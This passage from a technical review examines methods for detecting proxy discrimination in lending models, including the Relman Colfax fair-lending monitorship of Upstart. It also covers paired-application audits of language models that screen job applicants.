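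Upstart's *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models*, an undated company page, describes a version of this test. Upstart measures how well each variable predicts default or early repayment across all applicants, then again within a demographic group. A variable that loses most of its predictive power within the group may be a proxy. In the page's example, borrowers named James and Mary repay less often than those named Michael and Jessica. James and Mary were popular names in the 1950s, and Michael and Jessica in the 1990s, so the names correlate with age. Within an age group, they no longer predict repayment.

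This test doesn't depend on the lending model, so it can flag a variable that the current model ignores but a retrained one might use. Sharma objects that the result depends on the outcome being predicted, so the same feature could be a proxy when predicting one outcome but not another. That is arguably an advantage for an auditor of one lending model, who wants to know why the feature helps predict default.

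The test can also fail when the feature and the trait are nearly identical. Tschantz considers two identical columns that predict the outcome. Ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, gives each column half the weight. Either column's coefficient therefore halves when the other enters the model, so each looks like a proxy for the other. With lasso, which penalises absolute coefficients, either column might get no weight. The auditor then needs outside knowledge to decide which column is the proxy.

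A definition by Prince and Schwarcz, discussed by Weerts and colleagues, adds a causal requirement that the feature must predict the outcome because the trait itself leads to the outcome. Membership of a support group for Huntington's disease would meet this requirement if an insurer used it to predict health costs, because the gene causes the costs. Vocabulary might not meet it if a hiring model used it to judge applicants. If education widens people's vocabulary and also makes them less religious, the model would disadvantage religious applicants, but vocabulary would be predictive because of education, not religion.

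### Proxy use inside a model

A feature can reveal a trait without the model using that information. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with four postcodes, two mostly white and two mostly Black. A bank that lends only in the white postcodes uses postcode as a proxy for race, but a bank that lends in one white and one Black postcode does not, even though it has the same information.

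In another example, a bank hides its use of race by offering loans both in white postcodes and to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and would probably decline. The offers are not associated with race overall, so comparing approval rates would not reveal the bank's use of race. But its program still contains a step that separates white postcodes from Black ones.

To find such steps, Datta and colleagues break a model into its intermediate calculations. A calculation counts as proxy use if it meets thresholds for two quantities:

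1. Its association with the trait. They use a form of mutual information that is high only when the trait and the calculation each predict the other.
2. Its influence on the output. This is the probability that a decision changes when someone swaps the calculation's result for that of a randomly chosen person.

A human expert then decides whether each use is acceptable. In a decision tree trained on 125 Japanese credit applications without the gender column, the output's association with gender was only 0.005. The tree's first split, on whether the applicant was jobless, had an association of 0.020. Datta and colleagues note that a lender might justify this split because unemployment matters for repayment.

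The method needs the model's code, and the paper proves that some such access is unavoidable. No definition that considers only a model's inputs and outputs can meet all four conditions the paper treats as natural, such as never finding proxy use when the inputs are independent of the trait. The drawback is that the result depends on how the program is written. Two programs that make identical decisions can get different results, so a developer could hide a proxy by rewriting the code.

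Another problem with relying on thresholds is that their repair method can meet them while leaving a proxy in the model. In a tree trained on the US income data, the most troubling question was about family relationship, which largely encoded gender. The repair kept that question and replaced a later one about education with a constant, which reduced the relationship question's influence enough to meet the thresholds.

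Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, made the search practical for linear models. If a model predicts $\hat Y = \beta_1X_1 + \dots + \beta_nX_n$, they treat any partial sum

$$P = \alpha_1\beta_1X_1 + \dots + \alpha_n\beta_nX_n, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i \le 1,$$

as a possible proxy. Its association with the trait $Z$ is their squared correlation, and its influence is $\mathrm{Var}(P)/\mathrm{Var}(\hat Y)$. An optimisation procedure then looks for the most influential partial sum that meets the association threshold. In the postcode-only model, the whole prediction is such a sum, with an association of 0.36 and an influence of 1. Yeom and colleagues advise against thresholds much above 0.05, so their test would flag it.

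The whole model counts as one of its own components, so the test flags any model whose predictions correlate strongly enough with the trait, even one that uses only legitimate features that happen to differ between groups. Yeom and colleagues therefore let the auditor exempt one variable. A proxy is then acceptable if it would no longer be a proxy if the exempt variable were removed, and if it is not much more strongly associated with the trait than that variable is.

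They tried this on data from the Chicago police, who scored people's risk of involvement in a shooting. Without access to the police model, they trained a linear imitation that explained about 80% of the variation in its scores. The imitation contained only weak proxies for race, and much of the association came from gang membership, which they had exempted.

### Causal paths

Tests of reliance hold the other features fixed, but in life, changing one thing often changes others. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, take this into account. They start from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and label some effects of the trait as proxies. If a path of arrows runs from the trait through a proxy to the decision, there is potential proxy discrimination. There is actual proxy discrimination if changing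 the proxy from outside would change the distribution of decisions $R$, that is, unless

$$P(R \mid do(P=p)) = P(R \mid do(P=p'))$$

for all values $p$ and $p'$ of the proxy.

Suppose that living in postcode A adds $200 to a household's monthly costs, and a model raises predicted risk by 0.01 percentage points for every dollar of costs. Moving someone to postcode A then raises their predicted risk by 2 points, even if postcode isn't an input. Deleting postcode therefore doesn't remove its effect. Kilbertus and colleagues would keep it in the model with a weight of −2 points for postcode A, which cancels the effect that comes through costs. (If the proxy doesn't affect any other feature, deleting it is enough.)

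The lender can't find the $200 effect simply by comparing average costs in the two postcodes, because the groups living there might have different costs for other reasons. Kilbertus and colleagues also prove a more general limit for a related criterion, which treats every path from the trait as suspect unless it passes through a variable that people accept as legitimate. Two different causal graphs can produce the same data, and a model can satisfy the criterion under one graph but violate it under the other, so more data of the same kind would not settle whether the model satisfies it. Their paper includes no experiments.

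The causal definition also excludes some features that most people would call proxies. Tschantz imagines an employer who asks applicants whether they are willing to gather shopping carts, in order to avoid hiring workers with expensive health problems. Good health causes both this willingness and low health costs, but neither causes the other, so the definition doesn't count willingness as a proxy for health costs.

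### Logical definitions for single decisions

The tests so far assess a feature or a whole model. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, ask whether the decision about one person depended on a proxy. They look for a minimal explanation, which is a set of facts about the applicant that guarantees the decision regardless of the other facts, but would no longer guarantee it if any fact were removed from the set.

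In Sonna and Grastien's example from a German credit dataset, a model rates a man called Yahya a good risk. One explanation for the rating combines his age, his savings, the duration of his last loan, and the fact that he is single and borrowing for a car. This explanation doesn't mention gender, but it applies only to men because the dataset contains no single women borrowing for a car. Sonna and Grastien therefore count it as a factor in proxy discrimination. A decision can have several minimal explanations, and they call the decision biased only if every explanation mentions the protected trait or applies to just one group.

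They also define a feature as a proxy if, in some context, knowing its value lets one deduce the protected trait, while the context alone does not. For example, among applicants borrowing for a car, being single implies being male.

British courts apply a similarly strict rule in some direct discrimination cases. Weerts and colleagues cite a swimming pool that let people in free once they reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Only men could lose out because of the difference, so the criterion corresponded exactly with sex. The EU's Court of Justice has been less strict, finding that a workplace ban on large religious, political or philosophical signs could be direct discrimination even though some people wear such signs for political reasons.

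Exact rules are fragile when they come from data. In Yahya's case, a single woman who borrowed for a car would break the rule, and a small dataset may not include such a woman even if she exists. The definition also misses strong statistical proxies. In the postcode example, both groups live in both postcodes, so postcode never implies group and would not count as a proxy.

### Combinations of harmless-looking inputs

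Testing features one at a time can miss a proxy made of several features. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a school that once admitted only boys and later became mixed. Attendance alone is a weak predictor of sex, as is being over a certain age, but everyone over that age who attended is male. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* warns that a college could deliberately reduce East Asian admissions without considering race, by disfavouring a particular combination of variables.

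Yeom and colleagues used data on 1,994 US communities to train a linear model that predicted violent crime from 90 inputs, after removing those that measured race directly. The strongest association between a single input and a community's racial make-up was 0.73. A partial sum of 58 inputs was a stronger proxy, with an association of at least 0.85 and an influence of 0.34. Another partial sum varied 14.5 times as much as the model's output, because the rest of the model cancelled most of that variation. Exempting any one variable made little difference, since others could replace it.

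Checking every combination of inputs separately isn't practical. Ninety inputs form 4,005 pairs and 117,480 sets of three, and many would seem to predict the trait just by chance. Ceccon and colleagues avoid the search by training a classifier to predict the trait from all the inputs together, but the result doesn't show whether a particular lending model uses that information.

The searches inside models also have limits. The method of Yeom and colleagues works for linear models, where the parts add up. For decision trees, Datta and colleagues examine one expression at a time, so they can miss many expressions that each have a weak influence but together a strong one.

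### What feature-attribution scores show

Many developers explain their models with feature-attribution scores. SHAP, a popular method, takes the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the features. Each feature's share is the average change in the prediction when that feature is revealed, calculated over all possible orders of revealing the person's features one by one.

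In the postcode-only model, the average prediction is 15%. An applicant in postcode A gets 18%, so SHAP assigns +3 percentage points to postcode. This shows that the model relies on postcode for that applicant, but not why postcode is useful. The SHAP value would also be +3 if the two groups had identical default rates and postcode A had a weaker local economy.

The score can also depend on how the method treats correlated features. Suppose the lender's file also contains a telephone area code that corresponds exactly to the postcode, but the model doesn't use the area code. One version of SHAP varies the features independently and gives postcode +3 and area code 0. Another version fills in unrevealed features with values typical of people who share the revealed ones. The area code then determines the postcode, so each gets +1.5. An auditor using this version could wrongly conclude that the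 model relies on the area code.

A low attribution score doesn't rule out a causal proxy. Weerts and colleagues imagine a hiring model that gives a lot of weight to years of programming experience and almost none to degree subject, so the subject's attribution score would be close to zero. But if studying computer science leads people to start programming earlier, changing an applicant's subject would change their experience and therefore how the model scores them.

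Averages can also hide large effects on small groups. If a yes/no feature is true for 1% of applicants and raises their predicted risk by 20 points, its average absolute score is about 0.4 points, compared with 3 for postcode. A ranking by average score would place the feature low, even if everyone in that 1% belonged to the same minority. In a proxy made of 58 inputs, each input's score may look unremarkable.

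### Imputed demographics

Nearly all of these tests require data on each person's group, which lenders often don't have. Many US lenders therefore use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to a racial or ethnic group. Suppose two groups are equally common in the population, 70% of people with a certain surname belong to group 1, and so do 80% of people in a certain neighbourhood. The surname gives odds of 7 to 3 and the address gives odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying them gives odds of 28 to 3, or a probability of about 90%, that someone with that surname and address belongs to group 1. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group.

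Sharma shows how such estimates weaken the capacity test. If the average estimate is $\mu_1$ for true members and $\mu_0$ for everyone else, a region whose true group share is $p$ appears to have a share of

$$p\,\mu_1 + (1-p)\,\mu_0.$$

With $\mu_1 = 0.9$ and $\mu_0 = 0.1$, a region that is 95% group 1 appears to be 86%. If the group's base rate is 50%, the region would wrongly pass at $B = 19$. Sharma proposes lowering the threshold to 86% as well, which requires a sample of people whose group is known.

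The same errors affect the other statistical tests. The next table gives results for the postcode example if the lender randomly assigns 10% of each group to the wrong group.

| Test | With true groups | With 10% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor of postcode A for group 1 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Postcode gap after adding the group column | 0 points | 2.8 points |
| Squared correlation between postcode and group | 0.36 | 0.23 |

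Postcode has no predictive value of its own when the test controls for true group. With the noisy labels, almost half of the original 6-point gap between postcodes remains, because postcode helps correct the errors in the labels. A lender using those labels could wrongly conclude that postcode is partly a legitimate predictor, when it is only a stand-in for group.

Errors that aren't random can push the result in the other direction. BISG uses the applicant's address, so its estimates depend partly on postcode. In the extreme case, if a lender guessed group from postcode alone, postcode would add nothing to a model that already included the guess, even if postcode mattered for reasons unrelated to group. Sharma's correction fails here too, because it assumes that the errors are unrelated to the feature being tested. Upstart estimates applicants' demographics with BISG, so its test is probably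 least reliable for variables related to location or surname, which are among the most likely proxies for race.

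## Studies with full access to lending data and models

Most of the tests in the last section require a model's inputs, borrowers' repayment records and data on borrowers' protected traits, and lenders rarely publish all three. Researchers therefore tend to train their own credit models on whatever loan records they can get. They can test these models thoroughly, but lenders' models may rely on different features. Outsiders have seldom tested a lender's own model and published the results. The most detailed example is the inspection of Upstart, an online lending platform, from 2020 to 2024.

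### Gender in Taiwanese credit-card records

In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) trained twelve models to predict default from 30,000 credit-card records in Taiwan. Half were logistic regressions and half used XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. They left gender out of the inputs. Some models used age, education and marital status, and the others used only financial variables such as credit limits and recent payments.

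All twelve models did well on standard measures that compare outcomes for men and women. One had an adverse impact ratio of 0.99, yet marital status influenced its predictions more than any financial variable did, as measured by SHAP. The researchers also trained classifiers to predict gender from the other inputs, and the best reached an AUC of 0.65. They conclude that marital status, age and credit limit act as proxies for gender, and that ordinary fairness measures do not detect this.

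The evidence for this conclusion is fairly weak. About 25% of the customers defaulted, so a model that predicted no defaults would be right about 75% of the time and would treat men and women identically. The twelve models were right 76 to 78% of the time, so their good fairness scores may partly reflect how little they distinguish between customers.

The weight on marital status doesn't show that marital status is a proxy for gender either. Navya and colleagues could have tested this by adding gender to the model and checking whether marital status stopped being predictive. Instead they compared average SHAP values for men and women, and found the largest difference for age. But a logistic regression gives age the same weight for everyone, so in those models the averages can differ only because the men and women in the data differ in age. An AUC of 0.65 is also low compared with the 0.90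 that Gillis reached for marital status in Boston mortgage data.

Credit limit influenced the default predictions of the models with only financial inputs, and it also helped the classifiers predict gender. A bank sets that limit, so if it had given women lower limits than equally reliable men, a new model could learn the difference from a column that looks purely financial.

### Do diagnostic tools find what a model relies on?

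Lenders often buy software to explain their models. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) evaluated tools from seven companies, along with open-source ones, in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study for FinRegLab, a US nonprofit research organisation. They used a nationally representative set of credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. The team built four models for the tools to explain, and four of the companies supplied models of their own.

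The true explanation of a complex model is usually unknown, so the researchers tested the tools indirectly. They changed the inputs that a tool had identified as important and measured how much the predictions changed. They repeated this with randomly chosen inputs and with inputs closely correlated with the identified ones. If the tool had correctly identified what the model relied on, changing those inputs should have had the largest effect.

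FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) found that the best tools passed this test even on complex models. With the worst tools, changing the inputs they identified affected predictions less than changing other inputs, and sometimes moved predictions in an unexpected direction. Many of the tools that used SHAP did well, but some did not, so an auditor can't assume a tool is reliable because it uses SHAP. Even good tools sometimes identified different inputs for the same complex model. Their results were much more similar once the researchers grouped related inputs, such as payments 30, 60 and 90 days late.

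Some tools also identified inputs that strongly affected disparities between groups. But when the researchers tried the traditional remedy of dropping or adjusting a few of these inputs, accuracy fell and the adverse impact ratio barely improved. Automated searches that adjusted many inputs at once reduced disparities more, with a smaller loss of accuracy. FinRegLab suggests that these searches worked better because they drew on more features. This fits Gillis's simulation, in which deleting the most likely proxies still left a gap between groups.

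These results come from real credit records, so they are more informative about lending than the experiments with biographies. However, the researchers and vendors built the models for the study, had to infer who belonged to a minority, and could not see the names of some inputs. The funders included JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard charity.

### Alternative data

Alternative data means information that traditional credit files leave out, such as bank transactions, rent payments or education. It could help people with short credit histories, but it could also introduce new proxies for protected traits.

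FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025) combines bank-account data with credit bureau records and compares models' predictions with repayment on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. The machine-learning model that used both sources was the most accurate overall and in every subgroup. It also approved the most people overall, and in most subgroups at most risk thresholds.

The improvement within every subgroup is some evidence that the bank-account data are more than a proxy for group membership. But the comparison covers the data as a whole, so individual items could still be proxies.

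Lam (2024), in *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference*, proposes a way to use risky variables such as postcode. The lender trains its model with race as an input, so that postcode doesn't absorb the effect of race. When it scores applicants, it enters the same race for all of them. In symbols, it approves an applicant if

$$P(Y = 1 \mid A = a', X) < t,$$

where $Y=1$ means default, $A$ is race, $a'$ is the value entered for everyone, $X$ is the applicant's other data and $t$ is the highest acceptable risk.

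In the version of the postcode example where living in postcode A adds 4 percentage points to the default rate within each group, a model that leaves out group predicts a 10-point gap between the postcodes. With Lam's method and everyone entered as group 2, the model predicts 14% in A and 10% in B, so the gap is only the 4 points added by postcode. But it underestimates the risk of everyone in group 1 by 10 points, which the lender would have to correct for when setting prices or approval thresholds.

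Lam reports that the method improved accuracy across racial groups in a public survey of mortgage borrowers. The method needs people of every race at each value of a variable, so it can't separate the effect of attending a historically Black college from the effect of race if almost no white borrowers attended one. It also assumes that traditional credit data are not proxies at all, which Gillis's results make doubtful. If a variable means different things for different groups, as college attendance might, a lender that enters everyone as white judges them all by the pattern among white borrowers. Using the method would also be legally risky for a lender, because US law generally forbids race as a variable in a credit model.

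### How the Upstart inspection began

A few researchers have worked with a lender's own records. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, for example, used about 80,000 personal loans from a fintech platform. An outside team studying Upstart could also retrain the lender's model and search for alternative models.

The inspection grew out of a dispute over education data. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, concluded that lenders such as Upstart charged applicants from minority-serving colleges more than otherwise similar people. Upstart disputed this, but that December it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to have the law firm Relman Colfax test its model as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of four public reports, recounts this history.

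Before the testing began, Upstart changed the model to group colleges by graduates' incomes instead of students' average admission-test scores. It also adjusted those incomes for minority-serving colleges, where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group. Suppose graduates of minority-serving colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. The model treats a minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 like a college outside this group whose graduates earn $55,000, because both are 10% above their group's average.

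The monitor did not test what these changes achieved. Its findings therefore can't settle whether the original complaint was right.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) describes the three stages of Upstart's process. A machine-learning model predicts how likely an applicant is to default or repay early. A pricing program turns these predictions into an interest rate. Upstart then rejects the applicant if the rate exceeds every eligible partner bank's maximum.

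The monitor knew applicants' ages from their dates of birth but had to use estimates for other traits. Upstart supplied these, with race and national origin estimated using BISG and sex estimated from first names.

### Testing Upstart's inputs for proxies

To look for close proxies, the monitor first measured how well Upstart's inputs could predict each trait. It used two "surrogate" models, a ridge logistic regression and a random forest, and compared both with random guesses that matched each group's share of borrowers.

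The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of people labelled as group members who are members) with recall (the share of members the model identifies). A perfect model scores 1. The results for race come from the 2021 report, and those for sex and age come from Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022).

| Trait | Random guessing | Ridge logistic regression | Random forest |
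|---|---|---|---|
| Race and national origin | 0.434 | 0.495 | 0.480 |
| Sex | 0.649 | 0.748 | 0.694 |
| Age 62 or over | 0.062 | 0.557 | 0.538 |

The monitor considered the gains for race and sex too small to be practically significant, which is debatable for sex. By these figures, the better surrogate closed 11% of the gap between guessing and perfect prediction for race, 28% for sex and 53% for age. Only age had exact labels. Race and sex were estimated, and errors in those estimates could have made the two traits look harder to predict than they are.

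The monitor next scored each input separately by its information value. The usual formula is

$$\mathrm{IV} = \sum_b (p_b - q_b)\ln\frac{p_b}{q_b},$$

where $p_b$ is the share of group members who fall in band $b$ of the variable and $q_b$ is the share of everyone else who does. The monitor flagged any input above 0.3. In the postcode example, postcode would score 1.66.

No input reached 0.1 for race and national origin or 0.3 for sex, so the monitor did no further testing for these traits and concluded that individual inputs were unlikely to be proxies for them. Several inputs exceeded 0.3 for age, including the year of an applicant's most recent degree.

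For age, the monitor, Relman Colfax, therefore tested whether the flagged inputs were still useful within each age group. It trained Upstart's model only on borrowers under 62, with and without those inputs, and did the same for borrowers aged 62 or over. Removing the inputs did not have large effects on performance, but at least one effect was statistically significant, so the monitor concluded that the inputs were not working solely as proxies for age.

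Upstart had already limited some time-related inputs to make them less revealing. For instance, a lender might record every credit account older than 120 months as 120 months old, so that a 15-year-old account and a 40-year-old account have the same value in the model. The monitor recommended stricter limits for non-traditional variables such as graduation year, and Upstart adopted them.

### What the proxy tests could miss

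The test within age groups is sound in principle, but it doesn't measure how much of an input's value comes from age. A small but statistically significant effect shows that the value doesn't come solely from age, but most of it still could, which would make the input a close proxy. The monitor also removed the flagged inputs together, so one legitimate variable could have accounted for the whole effect. People under 62 also differ in age, so graduation year could help a model in that group by separating 25-year-olds from 55-year-olds.

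The monitor never ran this test for race or sex, because no input predicted either trait strongly enough. Like Sharma's capacity test, the information value can miss a close proxy. For example, a yes/no variable that is true for 63% of one group and 37% of another group of equal size has an information value of 0.28, so it would pass. If the groups' default rates were 20% and 10%, respectively, and the variable predicted default only through its link to group, borrowers with a yes would still have a default rate 2.6 points higher than those with a no.

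Many of Upstart's inputs were nearly identical, which can make a single input's importance misleading, so the monitor ran another check. It converted the inputs into principal components, kept those that explained 95% of the variation, and trained a surrogate to predict race from them. The surrogate did better than guessing until the monitor had removed about 200 of the remaining components, starting with the strongest predictors. Relman Colfax took this as a sign that no single component was a strong predictor. It also suggests that the information about race was spread across many inputs, as in redundant encoding. The components dropped in the first step could have held more of it, as low-variance components did for the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' networks.

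The monitor could not test how inputs interact inside Upstart's model, which is the most important limitation and one the monitor itself stressed. It therefore said it could not rule out proxies, and suggested that Upstart weigh this risk against the benefits of such a complex model.

Better software would not have solved this problem, because the tools that FinRegLab evaluated can't directly identify interactions inside complex models either. FinRegLab questions how much this matters, since an algorithm that searches for predictive patterns doesn't choose a variable as a pretext, as a biased developer might. It suggests that measuring unequal outcomes and looking for fairer models may be more useful. That approach is reasonable for a lender trying to reduce disparities, but it doesn't show whether the model relies on a proxy.

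### Approval disparities for Black applicants

The monitor measured unequal outcomes separately from proxies. It analyzed applicants from the first quarter of 2021 who met the basic requirements of at least one partner bank, and assigned them all the same loan amount and term. If the adverse impact ratio was below 0.90, it considered the disparity large enough to require a search for alternatives.

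Black and female applicants had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. Hispanic applicants, Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, and applicants aged 62 or over had higher rates than theirs. In Upstart's figures for the first quarter of 2022, Hispanic applicants also had a lower approval rate, but again only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. The public reports don't give the exact ratios.

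The monitor did not adjust for credit history or other measures of risk, because doing so could hide the effect of a variable that Upstart could replace with a less harmful one. The disparities therefore don't show that Upstart treated equally risky applicants differently, and Relman Colfax says the disparities alone do not demonstrate a legal violation.

### The search for a less discriminatory model

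To find alternatives, the monitor tried many combinations of Upstart's inputs. For each one, it adjusted the settings that control training, retrained the model, and measured both accuracy and disparities. It judged accuracy by Upstart's own error score, which covers default and early repayment. (The score's definition is confidential, but lower is better.)

The monitor also had to decide how much extra error was acceptable in an alternative model. Upstart measured error by cross-validation. It split its data into five equal parts, or folds, and tested the model on each fold after training it on the other four. From the variation across folds, the monitor calculated a standard error of 10 points for the current model's average error. Under the monitor's rule, an alternative would serve Upstart's business needs if its average error was no more than 10 points higher than the current model's.

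The monitor focused on two alternatives. The table compares them with the model that Upstart was using at the time of the analysis.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | Better still, with every tested group at 0.90 or above |
| Predicting default alone | About the same | Misses more defaulters, but its default predictions are more often right |
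| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2. It did not recommend Model 4, whose error was outside the 10-point band but within the 20-point band that corresponds to 95% confidence.

The profit estimates are probably too low for the alternative models, because they rest on the assumption that the current model's predictions are exactly right. If an alternative correctly approves someone whose risk the current model overestimates, the calculation still counts that loan as bad. The monitor also found signs that all three models overpredicted default.

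Upstart's data have a related weakness, because they show repayment only for approved applicants who took the loan. If earlier versions of the model had wrongly rejected reliable borrowers from some group, the data would have no repayment records for them, and retraining on the approved loans could repeat the mistake.

The monitor also required that an alternative not predict risk much less accurately for some groups than for others. It never checked Model 2 against this condition because Upstart had already replaced the model under study. Relman Colfax therefore recommended that Upstart apply the same methods to its current and future models instead of adopting Model 2. Whether a later version would have had a similarly good alternative is unknown.

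### Performance on later loans

A separate experiment tested whether small differences in error would persist on later loans. The monitor trained an XGBoost model on about four years of loans made before December 2018 and trained a less discriminatory version on the same borrowers. Neither was Upstart's full model, Model 2, or Model 4.

The less discriminatory version's error was 8.9 points higher on loans from the training period that the monitor had held back for testing, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from the first quarter of 2019. When the monitor split those later loans into five parts, the less discriminatory version did better on two of them.

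This suggests that some of the accuracy a lender gives up on past data would not have helped it with future borrowers. But the experiment covers only one pair of models and one quarter of later loans. It also has a data leak, because the monitor chose which inputs to remove using loans made up to early 2021, including the ones it later tested on. The monitor said it didn't know whether or in which direction this affected the results. The leak could have favoured the alternative, so the 0.4-point figure is weak evidence on its own.

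### What counts as equal performance

Upstart adopted almost all of the monitor's recommendations, including the proxy tests and the 0.90 threshold, but it rejected the rule for judging accuracy. It instead tests whether the difference in accuracy between two models on the same folds is statistically distinguishable from zero, which can lead to a different conclusion than the monitor's rule.

| | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Average |
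|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model's error | 990 | 1,010 | 970 | 1,030 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Alternative's error | 995 | 1,016 | 974 | 1,036 | 1,004 | 1,005 |
| Difference | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The current model's average has a standard error of 10 points, so the alternative is good enough under the monitor's rule. But some folds are harder than others for both models. The difference between the models hardly varies, with a standard error of about 0.4 points, so Upstart would conclude the alternative is worse.

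Upstart's method is better for testing whether one model is more accurate than another, but the monitor wanted to know whether the difference was large enough to matter in practice. Its band doesn't measure that directly, because the width depends partly on how many folds the lender uses. The monitor calculated that with 15 folds the band would shrink to about 5 points, though it thought that was too narrow. Model 2 would still have fallen just inside it, but an alternative at +7 would no longer have been acceptable, even though it was no less profitable than before.

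Upstart also argued that its business depends on giving lenders and investors the most accurate predictions possible, and that they are very sensitive to errors. Upstart evidently treats some differences as too small to matter, because it usually updates its model only if the new version improves the error score by at least 1 point, but Model 2's 4.8-point difference was not trivial by that standard.

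The monitor's strongest point is that lenders optimise their current models for a chosen error score, so a fairer alternative will often do slightly worse on that score. If any measurable loss disqualifies an alternative, a lender could search diligently and almost never change its model. Relman Colfax warned that testing could then become "window-dressing". It noted that some other lenders accept larger losses of accuracy than it had proposed for Upstart.

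A better rule might start from how much the extra errors would cost lenders and borrowers. The monitor tried to estimate this through profits, but it assumed the current model's predictions were correct, so its estimates could not show what Model 2 would really have cost. A trial on new loans would have given better evidence.

The parties never agreed on a standard, and the inspection ended in March 2024. Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* notes that Upstart offered its own approach to finding alternatives, which it said could substantially reduce approval disparities. The monitor did not verify this. In Upstart's new search technique, a second model detects disparities and helps the first reduce them. Upstart planned to use this technique when the adverse impact ratio fell below 0.80 and to keep a more traditional search for most ratios between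 0.80 and 0.90.

### Models pretrained on transaction histories

All these studies examined models that use named variables, such as credit limit or graduation year. A lender could instead pretrain a network on customers' bank transactions, for example by having it predict each customer's next payment, and then fine-tune it to predict default. None of the studies tested whether such a network's internal representation contains information about protected traits.

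The monitor's method would be hard to apply to such a network. Donations to a mosque could reveal religion and pension deposits could reveal age, but neither would appear as a column that a lender could score or delete. The individual numbers in the network's representation would have no obvious meaning either.

An auditor could first train probes to predict each trait from the representation, preferably using traits that customers reported themselves as labels. To test whether the model relies on a trait such as religion, the auditor could replace donations to a mosque with payments of the same size to a secular charity and see whether the predicted risk changed. The auditor could also run the monitor's test by training one default model on ordinary credit variables and another that also used the representation, then comparing them within each group.

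## Paired-application tests of language models that screen applicants

Researchers ran paired-application tests on employers long before language models screened applicants. In an experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, using names common among either Black or white Americans. Résumés with the white names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a gap of 1.6 points after controlling for employer and occupation.

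The researchers assign names to the résumés, so the name is unrelated to the applicant's qualifications, and a systematic difference in callbacks must come from the name. An employer would notice two identical résumés, but a language model can assess the same application under both names with no record of the other assessment.

Webster (2025) points out in *Fairness Is Not Enough* that a name can signal social class, region and immigration history as well as race. So the test measures the effect of everything the model associates with the name.

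### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao and colleagues created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs, making 24,024 pairs. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers prompted each of 14 language models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

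Only pairs with different answers contribute to the gap, which is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{b - c}{n},$$

where $b$ is the number of pairs in which only the white name got a yes, $c$ is the number in which only the Black name did, and $n$ is the number of pairs. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443, so the gap was 510/24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

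Nine of the 13 newer models significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and none significantly favoured white names. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. A similar test with 48,048 pairs of men and women covered 13 of the models. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while ten of the 12 newer models in this test favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. The table shows five of the models.

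| Model | White minus Black callback rate (points) | Male minus female callback rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

Gao and colleagues suggest that the training developers do after pretraining caused the reversal. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and only one of their models dates from before 2024. The models also differ in ways other than age. Meta released two of the Llama models four months apart in 2024, and the smaller favoured Black names by 3.01 points while the larger had no significant gap.

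The average gap also understates how often a name changed a decision. The smaller Llama model gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Given its gap, it must have favoured the Black name in about 2,180 of those pairs and the white name in about 1,460. Some of these differences may be due to particular names rather than race.

### Salaries and descriptive words

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction when they asked models about pay. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills but differed in name, title, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women.

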